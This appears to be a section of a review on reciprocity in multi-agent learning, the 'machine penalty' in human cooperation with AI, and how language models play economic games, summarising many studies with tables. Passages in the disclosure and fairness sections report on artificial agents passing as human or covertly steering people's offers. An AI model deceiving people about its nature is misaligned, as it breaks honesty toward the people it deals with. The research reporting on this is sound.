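Reciprocating agents cooperated with each other almost as well as unconditional cooperators did, and lost much less to defectors. Of the four types of agent, only the reciprocating agent made its partner better off cooperating than defecting. A new selfish agent learned to cooperate when it learned the game with a reciprocating agent, but learned to take all the coins when its partner cooperated unconditionally.

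The grim-trigger agent failed because it treated any move its own cooperative policy would not have made as a defection. There are many harmless routes to a coin, so two such agents soon mistook each other's moves for defections and stopped cooperating. Judging moves by what the partner gains avoids this problem, but it requires an accurate simulator and a lot of computation during play.

### Judging a partner by one's own rewards

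An agent cannot evaluate moves that it doesn't see. For such cases, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, proposed a simpler rule:

1. Learn a cooperative and a selfish policy as before.
2. Simulate many games to find how much the agent should have earned by each step if its partner cooperates, and how much if its partner defects.
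3. Set a threshold between the two, close to the lower end of what it earns with a cooperator.
4. During the game, cooperate while its own total is above the threshold and play selfishly while it is below.

They tested the rule in a fishing game with two agents on opposite sides of a lake. A young fish is worth 1 to whoever catches it, but if left alone, it swims across and is then worth 3 to the other agent. Neither agent can see what the other catches. Agents using the rule cooperated with cooperators and soon limited how much they lost to defectors.

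Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that, under certain conditions, a partner that keeps the agent's average reward below the threshold cannot earn more in the long run than it would from mutual defection. In a short game with unpredictable rewards, however, the agent can mistake bad luck for defection or miss a defection because of good luck. They showed this with a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2, so both do best if neither ever scores. In a risky version, the other player has a one in ten chance of losing 20 points and otherwise loses nothing, so the average loss is still 2.

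| | Ordinary Pong: result against a defector | Ordinary Pong: partner's gain from cooperating | Risky Pong: result against a defector | Risky Pong: partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −18.4 | −12.3 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Judge by own rewards | −4.6 | 3.3 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Judge by partner's gain | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

The two reciprocating agents performed about equally well in the ordinary game. In the risky game, defecting against the agent that tracked only its own rewards became profitable again. The other agent could still recognize an attempt to score as a defection, even when the attempt did no damage.

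### Matching a partner's niceness

Both of these designs switch between full cooperation and full defection. In Cleanup, agents can clean a little or a lot, and the group may do best if some clean while others eat, so no single cooperative policy exists to compare a partner with. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, instead trained agents they call imitators to match how nice another agent is:

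1. The imitator learns to predict its own future reward from the other agent's situation, and again from that situation together with the other agent's action. The difference between the predictions measures how nice the action was.
2. It adds up the niceness of the other agent's actions, giving less weight to older ones.
3. It applies the same measure to its own actions.
4. It loses reward in proportion to the square of the difference between the two totals.

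In Coins, the imitators learned that taking their partner's coin was harmful (an average niceness of −0.35) and taking their own was neutral. They and their selfish partners did better than pairs of selfish agents, but did not reach the near-perfect cooperation of Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents. Eccles and colleagues think those agents did better because they switched between two very different policies, which gives the partner a clearer signal.

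Eccles and colleagues put one selfish agent with four imitators in the games Cleanup and Harvest, and the group earned far more than five selfish agents. In Cleanup, the selfish agent periodically went to clean, and several imitators followed. It learned to do this because when it stopped cleaning, the imitators stopped too, and there were fewer apples to eat. The imitators had to respond during the game for this to work. When the researchers trained them only to copy the selfish agent's general way of playing, without the reward for matching its niceness, the group did no better than selfish agents.

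Cooperation lasted only while the imitators were present. When copies of the trained selfish agent went on learning without them, they soon stopped cleaning. The selfish partners were all still learning, so the results don't show how imitators would fare against an agent that never cleans regardless of what they do. The method also assumes that both agents have the same actions and payoffs, since the imitator scores its own behavior with a measure it learned from the other agent.

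### Do selfish learners discover reciprocity?

Designers built reciprocity into all of these agents. Two selfish agents could in principle learn it, but they usually learn to defect. Early in training, both act roughly at random. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a random partner earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3, so each learns to defect. After that, an agent that tries cooperating gets 0 instead of 1. The agents escape mutual defection only if one starts rewarding cooperation while the other cooperates often enough to learn from the reward. Giving them a memory of past moves makes this possible, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

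In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated 100,000 pairs of selfish learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. A strategy consisted of a probability of cooperating in the first round and another for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Each learner repeatedly tried a small change to its strategy and kept the change if its own payoff rose. Most pairs ended in mutual defection, and only about 6 per cent ended in mutual cooperation.

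Most pairs did end up cooperating when one of the two learners used a different rule, even though the other was still selfish. This fair-minded learner usually keeps changes to its strategy that raise the pair's total earnings when the two are earning similar amounts, and changes that narrow the gap when they are not. If both start by always defecting, their earnings are equal, so the fair-minded learner accepts changes that make it cooperate occasionally. It can then learn to cooperate mainly after its partner has cooperated, which makes cooperation profitable for the partner. If its earnings fall too far behind, the rule favors changes that make it less generous. The rule requires the learner to know how a change would affect both players' earnings.

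McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules evolve according to their payoffs. Selfish learning did well when the rules changed about as fast as strategies. When the rules changed more slowly, so that each had time to affect the partner's behavior, learners with some concern for others could invade a population of selfish ones in many of the standard two-player games.

This seems to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose agents evolved selfish rewards in Cleanup when selection favored individual earnings. A likely reason is that a learner in a two-player game gets the whole benefit of making its partner more cooperative, while a learner in a group of five shares that benefit with the others.

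Selfish learners sometimes manage without a fair-minded partner. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe experiments with Q-learning, a method in which an agent keeps a table of how much reward it expects from each action in each situation. After acting, it changes the relevant entry to

(1 − *a*) × old value + *a* × (reward + *g* × best value in the new situation).

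A low *a* means the agent retains past experience, and a high *g* means it gives weight to future rewards. Pairs with both a low *a* and a high *g* learned to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The temptation to defect was small in the example shown, with payoffs of 1.2 for defecting on a cooperator and 1 for mutual cooperation.

### Fair splits between selfish learners

In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to a repeated ultimatum game. Two agents took turns as proposer and could offer 30, 50 or 80 per cent of the money. The responder chose one of the same three figures as the least it would accept. Agents that retained little experience or gave little weight to future rewards settled on offers of 30 per cent. When agents retained more experience and gave future rewards more weight (*a* = 0.1, *g* = 0.9), most offers and demands were 50 per cent.

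Proposers soon stopped offering 80, and responders stopped demanding it. From then on, a responder receiving 30 would sometimes demand 50. If the proposer raised its offer, the agents stayed at an equal split, and if not, the responder went back to accepting 30. Take a responder who keeps that role throughout, a case in which the main result also held. Refusing once costs it 30, and success brings 20 more in every later round. If it is certain that the proposer will give in, refusing is worthwhile when

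20 × *g*/(1 − *g*) ≥ 30,

which means a *g* of at least 0.6.

People who refuse offers in one-shot games have no later rounds in which to benefit, so Zheng and colleagues go too far when they conclude that learning from experience is enough to explain the emergence of fairness. Their result may show how people could acquire a habit of refusing. The available offers also affected the result. An equal split was the only option between 30 and 80, and when the low offer was 45 instead of 30, agents settled on it about as often as on 50.

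### Learning from varied partners

An agent trained with only one partner may learn a habit that suits only that partner. Automated training, mostly by artificial evolution, produced 11 of the top 16 programs in Knight and colleagues' expanded tournament. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that tit-for-tat never came first in 50,000 repetitions of an earlier tournament of 176 strategies.

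The best programs in the expanded tournament cooperated closely with one another but apparently exploited weaker ones. An agent can therefore succeed against varied partners without always returning cooperation, by reciprocating with those that retaliate and taking advantage of those that don't. This is another reason not to make an agent cooperate unconditionally.

Training can also produce more cooperative strategies. According to Zheng and colleagues' 2026 review, Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning with several agents to find a strategy called memory-two bilateral reciprocity. It outperformed most known strategies in pairwise play, and it spread through simulated populations and made them more cooperative.

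### Retaliation after mistakes

Tit-for-tat's worst result in Axelrod's first tournament was 225 points, against a program called Joss that usually copied its partner's last move but occasionally defected without provocation. After Joss's first unprovoked defection, the two programs took turns retaliating. When Joss made another during this alternation, both programs defected for the rest of the game, so they scored little more than the 200 points each would have got if both had always defected.

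Accidents have similar effects even when both players use tit-for-tat. If each move has the same small chance of going wrong, two tit-for-tat players eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes. They average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 per round, the same as if both chose at random. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1 per cent of moves in the second tournament, average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent and tit-for-tat dropped below tenth place. Borufsen's program, which has rules for escaping alternating and mutual defection, came tenth.

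A reciprocating agent can limit the damage by forgiving some of its partner's defections. Suppose it forgives a third of them. A partner that defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 2 immediately but has a two-thirds chance of losing 3 in the next round. The expected loss is also 2, so with a long game ahead, the partner gains nothing by defecting. If the agent forgave more often, the partner would gain by defecting occasionally.

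Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent makes the same compromise. With a higher threshold for punishment, the agent is less likely to retaliate by mistake, but a partner can gain more before it responds. After each punishment the agent cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime. One error therefore need not end cooperation permanently, but a persistent defector can exploit the agent each time it resumes cooperating.

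## What happens when people play against artificial agents?

De Jong and colleagues wanted agents to follow human standards of fairness so that the agents could deal successfully with people. This assumes that people treat a fair machine the way they treat a fair person. But in many experiments, people cooperate less with a machine than with a person, which researchers call the machine penalty. Its size depends on whether the players meet again, whether they can talk and who receives the machine's earnings.

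### Agents that cooperate as often as people

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, came close to testing the assumption directly. They recorded how often people in the United States cooperated with one another in four one-shot games, then had an artificial agent cooperate at the same rates. Participants knew whether their partner was a person or an AI, and read that the AI was being developed to reason much as humans do.

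In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. In chicken, a player gains by defecting only if the partner cooperates. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. The table shows the percentage who cooperated.

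| | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74 | 78 | 68 | 79 |
| Trust game, second player | 75 | 34 | 66 | 56 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49 | 36 | 41 | 42 |
| Chicken | 69 | 56 | – | – |
| Stag hunt | 86 | 80 | – | – |

The American participants took advantage of the AI mainly when they gained points by doing so, and they felt guilty about exploiting a person but not about exploiting the AI. Distrust doesn't explain these results, because participants expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a person, and second players in the trust game already knew that their partner had cooperated. A wish to beat the machine doesn't explain them either. In the stag hunt, a player who expects cooperation can outscore the partner only by giving up points, and there the difference between cooperation with the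 AI and with people was small and not significant.

The 2025 paper's claim that this exploitation is absent in Japan is too strong. Among Japanese participants who played second in the trust game or expected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, 69 per cent cooperated with a person and 61 per cent with the AI. That difference was not significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a considerable one. There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI also reported more guilt than Americans who had done so, averaging 2.5 compared with 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6.

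### Unfair offers from a computer

People are also less inclined to punish a machine. Sanfey and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, scanned the brains of 19 responders as each received ten offers supposedly from people and ten from a computer. Each offer divided $10, and half were equal splits. The researchers had fixed the supposedly human offers in advance to make the two sets identical. Responders refused offers of $1 and $2 significantly more often when they thought a person had made them. Low offers attributed to people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a brain region associated with anger and disgust.

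This fits the idea that people refuse low offers out of resentment. But refusing a computer's offer presumably took money from nobody, so it was also pointless as punishment. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, avoided this problem by having ChatGPT make decisions for a real participant, who received the earnings. Their main experiment had 2,905 participants.

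| | Person decides | ChatGPT decides for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| First players who trusted in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Average ultimatum offer (equal split is 5) | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Lowest ultimatum offer accepted | 4.12 | 4.17 |

Responders demanded very slightly more from ChatGPT than from a person, a difference in the opposite direction to Sanfey's 2003 result. People may accept unfair offers from a computer only when no person gains from the unfairness. The procedures also differed, since Dvorak's responders stated a minimum in advance and Sanfey's reacted to actual offers.

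In the prisoner's dilemma, the gap was 7 percentage points, compared with 13 in the American experiment by Karpus and colleagues. So part of the machine penalty may come from people thinking that exploiting a machine hurts nobody, although the experiments also differed in their samples and agents. The penalty remained even when participants knew that a person would bear the cost, and personalizing ChatGPT's decisions with that person's answers to seven questions about their character did not remove it either.

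### What disclosure costs

If people cooperate less with partners they know are machines, a machine can do better by passing as human. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. About half played with a person and half with a learning program called S++. Within each group, the researchers told about half the participants the truth about their partner and misled the rest.

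People cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with the program and 41 per cent with other people. The difference arose mainly because cooperation between people declined over time. Believing that the partner was a program lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, whether or not it was true. The effect wasn't significant in the first round, before anyone had seen the partner act. It was significant in the second and third, even after allowing for what the partner had done, and the gap lasted through all 50 rounds. Another 190 people played after reading that participants do better if they treat the program as human, but this made no difference.

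The way S++ learns may have widened the gap. It chooses among ready-made strategies and looks for a different one when its earnings fall below an aspiration level. That level starts at 3 points, the payoff from mutual cooperation, and moves gradually toward what the program has been earning. People defected more when they knew they were playing a program, so the aspiration levels of those programs fell further, and a program with a lower aspiration level is less likely to try to restore cooperation.

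### Machines that can talk

In an earlier project, reported in *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) compared 25 algorithms across many two-player games, and S++ performed best overall. It quickly learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but when it played four repeated games with people, mutual cooperation occurred in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either.

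Crandall and colleagues then gave the program cheap talk, which means non-binding messages that don't affect the payoffs. At the start of each round, the new version, S#, could choose from a fixed set of messages that included proposals, praise and threats. Its messages described the strategy it was actually following, and it favored strategies that fitted its partner's latest proposal. In the final study, 66 people played three repeated games with one another and with S#. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#. S# did about as well as a human partner. Two S# programs playing each other did better still, because people sometimes broke their promises or abandoned cooperation that was working.

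Players couldn't see who their partner was, and many couldn't tell S# from a person. The experiment therefore shows that a machine can reach human levels of cooperation with people, but not that it can do so when they know it is a machine.

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people each play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 and an 80 per cent chance of another round. Most played with the language model GPT-5.2 and were told that they were playing with an AI. Without conversation, they cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds. This rose to 84 per cent with one chat before each game and 85 per cent with a chat before every round. People who chatted with another person before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less often than those who chatted with the AI, though this gap was no longer significant in the last three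 games.

So there was no machine penalty when people could talk. But no human pairs played in silence, so the experiment doesn't show that there would have been a penalty without talking. The high cooperation also doesn't show that people cared about the AI's earnings, because GPT-5.2 mostly played like tit-for-tat, and even a selfish person should cooperate against that strategy. Steady cooperation earns 30/0.2 = 150 on average, while constant defection earns 37 + 17 × 4 = 105. Chatting may have helped mainly by making the AI's intentions clear.

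In one-shot games the partner cannot retaliate, so that explanation doesn't apply. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* describes an experiment in which people exchanged messages with language-model agents before making a single decision. The 2024 paper had 1,152 participants, and the agents were instructed to be selfish, cooperative or fair. The fair agents drew as much cooperation as people did, but the selfish and cooperative ones did not (an earlier version was titled *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, 2024). This is the best evidence in these experiments that a human-like concern for fairness helps an agent deal with people. It also agrees with Karpus's finding that people exploit a machine's kindness when they can.

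### When other people may be using AI

In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, participants who had the option delegated 38 per cent of their decisions to ChatGPT when the other player could respond to the delegation, and 41 per cent when the other player couldn't tell. People who knew only that their partner might have delegated behaved much as they did toward a person.

Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, found that people can cooperate less when others might be using AI. Participants played a one-shot public goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4. Among those not allowed to consult AI, the 81 who knew that nobody in their group was allowed to use it contributed an average of 9.53 tokens. The 80 who knew that some of the others might be allowed to use it contributed an average of 7.39 tokens, 22 per cent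 less.

Ordinary conditional cooperation explains little of this fall. Participants expected the others to give 7.28 tokens instead of 7.79, a difference that was not significant. With the average slope of 0.43 that Fischbacher and Gächter measured, this difference would lower contributions by only about 0.2 tokens. The amount participants thought others considered appropriate fell more, from 8.64 to 6.61 tokens. They also felt less close to group members who might use AI. Some may have resented a rule that applied to them and not to others, and the design can't separate that resentment from their view of AI.

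Participants also could not have known what advice an AI would give. When Atella-Suri and Kube described the game to two chatbots 100 times each, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 of its answers. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing in 43 and everything in 54.

The result was only narrowly significant on a one-sided test, and an experiment with an openly artificial group member found no such effect. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put 236 people into groups of three humans and one program for ten rounds. They labeled the program either human or AI, and it always contributed everything, always contributed nothing or matched the group's previous average. Contributions fell from about 40–50 tokens out of 100 to 30–40 under both labels, and the data rule out an effect of the label larger than about 4 tokens.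 But the setting made it easy to accept a machine, because participants saw only the group's total and couldn't single out the program, and their contributions still benefited two other people.

### Agents that organize cooperation among people

An agent can also help people cooperate with one another. In 2022 Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind used reinforcement learning to design a rule for dividing the proceeds of a public goods game in which some players started with more money than others. They trained the rule on simulated players that imitated human ones, and rewarded it for winning votes. Real players then tried it alongside rules designed by people, and a majority preferred the learned one. The learned rule paid players according to the share of their own money they had contributed, so a poor player who gave everything counted as generous. Players who gave less than about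 half of their money got almost nothing back.

A majority vote is a questionable goal when players have unequal wealth, because a rule can win by favoring most players at the expense of a few. But this approach does not require choosing an α and β for the agent. The system uses people's behavior to learn how they will respond and their votes to learn what they want.

Kevin McKee and colleagues used a similar method in 2023 to train an agent that recommended which members of a network should make or break links. In groups that it advised, 77.7 per cent of people cooperated at the end of the game, compared with 42.8 per cent in networks that never changed. The agent moved defectors into small neighborhoods of cooperators, where they became more cooperative, rather than isolating them as earlier methods had done.

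Koster and colleagues later trained an agent to allocate a shared resource among people who then chose how much to give back. The agent learned to be more generous when the resource was plentiful and to temporarily give less to people who had kept too much. The researchers based a simpler, explainable rule on what it had learned, and players liked this version better.

### Moving people toward fairness in disguise

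Adding artificial players to a group can also influence it. Santos, Pacheco and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents*, studied an ultimatum game in which a proposer makes an offer to a group. In their online experiment, people offered more when more responders had to accept. In a simulation where players imitated whoever earned the most, a few programs that made high offers and refused low ones helped fairness persist, even when few responders had to accept. Their refusals made low offers less likely to succeed.

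Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023), in *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, modeled the ordinary ultimatum game in a population that doesn't know it includes programs. The simulated people again imitate those who earn more, which without the programs drives offers toward zero. The programs are more likely to accept higher offers. When they propose, they estimate the least that each person will accept and offer exactly that, so demanding more pays. Three outcomes are possible:

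- People become fairer to everyone.
- Offers among people still fall to zero.
- People make the programs acceptable offers but refuse one another's, because they have learned to demand too much.

Moving everyone toward fairness is difficult if the programs are rare. Suppose they account for one encounter in ten. A person who raises an offer gives away money in the other nine, where a lower offer would have been enough, so extra acceptances from the programs have to make up for the loss. If programs accept offers of 25 per cent half the time, for example, Cimpeanu and Stewart's equation implies that their acceptance rate must rise at least as steeply as a climb from about 12 per cent for an offer of 21 per cent to 88 per cent for an offer of 29 per cent. The third outcome disappears if the programs require offers of about half.

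Cimpeanu and Stewart found that these agents could often achieve the best results even when people knew they were artificial. But in a repeated donation game, where players can pay to give each other a larger benefit, deception made it easier to increase cooperation. The model assumes that the agents can estimate each person's minimum, which real agents may not be able to do.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that such a disguise could be acceptable only if the people being deceived consent to it. Asking for consent at the time would reveal the machine, so people would have to agree beforehand to a general policy. One such policy would be to warn people that any partner might be artificial without identifying which ones are. This kind of uncertainty did no harm in Dvorak's experiment, but in Atella-Suri and Kube's much smaller one, knowing that others might be using AI was enough to reduce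 contributions.

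## Do language models play these games as people do?

Language models first learn to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, most of it by people. Developers then tune them to give better answers, partly by using people's ratings of their responses. Both stages could make the models play economic games somewhat as people do, because the text is full of people sharing, keeping promises and getting even, and raters may prefer answers that sound considerate. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found some evidence that tuning matters. In a public goods game, tuned versions of the Qwen 2.5 models contributed more in the first round than untuned ones.

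The text that language models are trained on also includes game theory textbooks, which explain why a selfish player defects, and decades of published experiments in which proposers offer about 40 per cent. A model might therefore match people's average behavior by repeating a published result. To test for this, researchers have to change the game so that the familiar answer is no longer a good one.

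### Early models were more generous than people

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews 15 studies that compared language models with people. In one of the best known, Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues (2024) compared models' choices with those of 88,595 people on the MobLab platform. On average, the models' choices were statistically indistinguishable from those of a randomly chosen person, but where they differed, the models tended to be more generous and cooperative. Brookins and DeBacker (2023) reported that GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37 per cent for people.

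Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and other models play repeated games. The models did well in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where players benefit from looking after their own interests. They did worse than people in the battle of the sexes, where two players who prefer different outcomes, like Rabin's opera and boxing fans, have to coordinate.

A language model can cooperate often while responding little to the payoffs. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* compares GPT-4o with 112 people in six versions of a prisoner's dilemma played in turn. Depending on the payoffs, between 15 and 50 per cent of people returned cooperation. GPT-4o did so at least 90 per cent of the time in every version, and raising the imaginary value of a point from 50 cents to $5,000 made no difference. It also predicted that only 67 per cent of other players would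 return cooperation, while people's expectations were close to their own behavior. GPT-4o seems to have followed a rule of cooperating with cooperators, largely regardless of the payoffs.

### Models that reason often cooperate less

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four such models with counterparts that answer directly. Each model played each game 100 times. In the public goods game, four players each contributed everything or nothing to a shared fund, which was then doubled.

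| Model without and with reasoning | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributing to the public good | Share given as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% | 50%, 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% | 47%, 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% | 49%, 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% | 41%, 32% |

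Cooperation fell in every pair, but only slightly for Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 already defected almost every time in the prisoner's dilemma. The effect of reasoning therefore varies between models.

Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps by having it answer smaller questions first. With 15 steps, its contribution rate fell from 96 to 33 per cent. GPT-4o wrote the questions itself, and in one trial the last step was to "ensure self-interest". Some of the fall may therefore come from adopting a selfish goal rather than from thinking longer.

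Groups of four GPT-4o models earned an average of 3,932 points together over ten rounds, while groups of four o1 models earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at about 58 per cent and fell below 50 per cent because GPT-4o reduced its contributions more than o1 raised its own.

Li and Shirado compare this with the theory that people are generous by instinct and selfish on reflection. But when 21 laboratories tested that theory, making people decide quickly did not raise contributions overall. If thinking longer makes some models more selfish, models may differ from people in this way.

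In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could enforce cooperation by rewarding and punishing one another and a group without these options. In a human experiment with the same choice, people contributed an average of 18.3 of their 20 tokens. Among models that answer directly, Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 and the other three contributed about 14 or 15. The reasoning models contributed from 5.4 for o1-mini to 12.6 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting.

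Results from o3-mini do not clearly support the idea that reasoning causes free riding. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest reasoning setting to 11.1 at the middle setting and 12.6 at the highest, although about 30 per cent of contributions at the highest setting were 5 tokens or less.

Llama reached human levels of contribution while punishing only about once for every 17 rewards, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. GPT-4o hardly punished at all. In this game a reward moves one token from one player to another, which leaves the group's total unchanged, while a punishment costs one token and destroys three more.

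### Similar first moves, different games

Researchers who want to use models in place of human participants need them to match people over a whole game. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested this with a set of experiments called SILICA, which covers 9,115 runs of 12 models. All 12 are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card and are much less capable than frontier models. Only one has reasoning training, and it is a small model that learned from a larger one.

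Bin Tareaf took the human figures from published research and decided beforehand that a model had to come within 10 percentage points of them for contributions and within 5 for ultimatum offers. One model had too few runs of the public goods game to count.

| | People | Range of model averages | Models that matched people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods contribution, first round | 50% | 15–100% | 8 of 11 |
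| Public goods contribution, tenth round | 15% | 0–100% | 0 of 11 |
| Cooperation in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma | 20–50% | 0–100% | 0 of 12 |
| Ultimatum offer | 40% | 20–60% | 1 of 12 |

No model matched people in the dictator game either. In the public goods game, seven models contributed more at the end than at the start, three did not change and one contributed less. A simple program that cooperated conditionally matched people much better, with its contributions falling from 48 to 7 per cent. Teo also found that Qwen 2.5 models of all six sizes kept their contributions flat or raised them, and did not defect in an announced last round.

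Even the match in the first round is limited evidence that the models play as people do. Two of the eight models contributed half of their tokens with almost no variation between runs. People also contribute half on average, but that average combines free riders, full contributors and everyone in between. A model that picks the midpoint would match the average without reproducing this range of behavior.

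The models' failure in the prisoner's dilemma depends partly on the human range they were compared with, which comes from Mengel's meta-study. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) uses data in which people with a fixed partner cooperated in 56 per cent of 100 rounds, which is also outside that range. Still, few of Bin Tareaf's twelve models were close to typical human play, since ten cooperated at least 73 per cent of the time and the other two at most 7 per cent.

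The models also differ from people in how they respond to changing partners. In Gao and Raffo's human data, cooperation fell to 28.5 per cent when partners changed every round. None of the five small models they tested came close to reproducing this fall, and two cooperated more when partners changed. The experiment was modest, and its prompt oddly told each model that it was a human with limited ability to calculate.

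When Bin Tareaf let agents pay to punish one another, final contributions fell in four of the nine models that could be compared, by as much as 53 per cent of the endowment. The falls were largest in the models that spent the most on punishment, and contributions didn't change in two models that never punished. Bin Tareaf concludes that these agents respond to punishment in the opposite way to people. The correlation across models doesn't establish this, because agents may also punish more when contributions are already falling. The human figure used for comparison also comes from a single experiment, and punishment doesn't always raise contributions among people. It made no significant difference in five of the 16 cities Herrmann and colleagues studied.

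### Remembering or calculating

Bin Tareaf's most informative test changes the ultimatum game. In the new version, refusing pays the responder 40 points instead of nothing, so a selfish responder should refuse anything less. Someone who dislikes inequity should do almost the same. With the average human α of 0.47 and β of 0.33, and assuming that the proposer still gets nothing, refusing is worth 40 − 0.33 × 40 = 26.8. Accepting an offer *s* is worth

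*s* − 0.47 × (100 − 2*s*) = 1.94*s* − 47,

which is higher only when *s* is above 38. A model that has merely learned that people refuse less than about a third would accept 33 or 37 and lose points.

This test required fixed offers because, when the same model played both roles, its proposers rarely offered between 30 and 40, where the two explanations differ. Bin Tareaf therefore presented every responder with offers from 10 to 50 under both the old and the new rule.

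- **R1-Distill**, the one model with reasoning training, refused offers up to 37 in more than 95 per cent of games and accepted 40 or more.
- **Qwen3-32B** had no clear threshold under the ordinary rule. Under the new one it refused up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, close to the usual human threshold.
- **Qwen3-8B** accepted everything under both rules, even 10 points when refusing would have paid 40.

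Two other models raised their thresholds but not to the right level, and two lowered theirs. An average rejection rate would hide these differences. For example, a model that refuses nearly everything would seem to respond well to the new rule even if it also refused everything under the old one.

Bin Tareaf gave Qwen3-32B a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs altered so that cooperation was the better choice in every round, including the last. The model never defected in the first nine rounds, but it defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. It seems to have carried over the familiar advice to defect at the end of the standard game.

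Memorization does not fully explain how language models play these games. Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognized the experiments, and their answers did not predict how they played. Five of the twelve models cooperated in every round of a prisoner's dilemma with a known end, where the textbook solution is constant defection. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* argues that language models retrieve the textbook solution in well-known games, but these five did not play it.

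### Small changes to the prompt

Some models respond to details of the prompt that are irrelevant to the game. Listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and 40 points in Llama 3.1. In 71 comparisons, Bin Tareaf changed only how the prompt presented the same information, and behavior changed significantly in 8 of them.

Changing the content of the prompt had an effect in 56 of 111 comparisons. Some of these effects are reasonable, since a person told to act selfishly would also cooperate less. Others are harder to defend, such as the 99-point drop in Qwen3-8B's cooperation when it was asked to think step by step. A researcher who tested only one model with one prompt could have reported almost any result.

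### Newer and larger models

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models played against one another and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. They performed similarly in games of coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer predicted cooperation better than a model's size, generation or reasoning ability did. Anthropic's four largest models each cooperated 69 to 72 per cent of the time, and its two smaller Haiku models about 40 per cent.

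Cooperation also changed between model generations. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6 per cent for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Not all of OpenAI's newer models cooperated so rarely, since the larger GPT-5.4 did so 48 per cent of the time. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. A company that upgrades its agents may therefore get very different behavior even with the same instructions.

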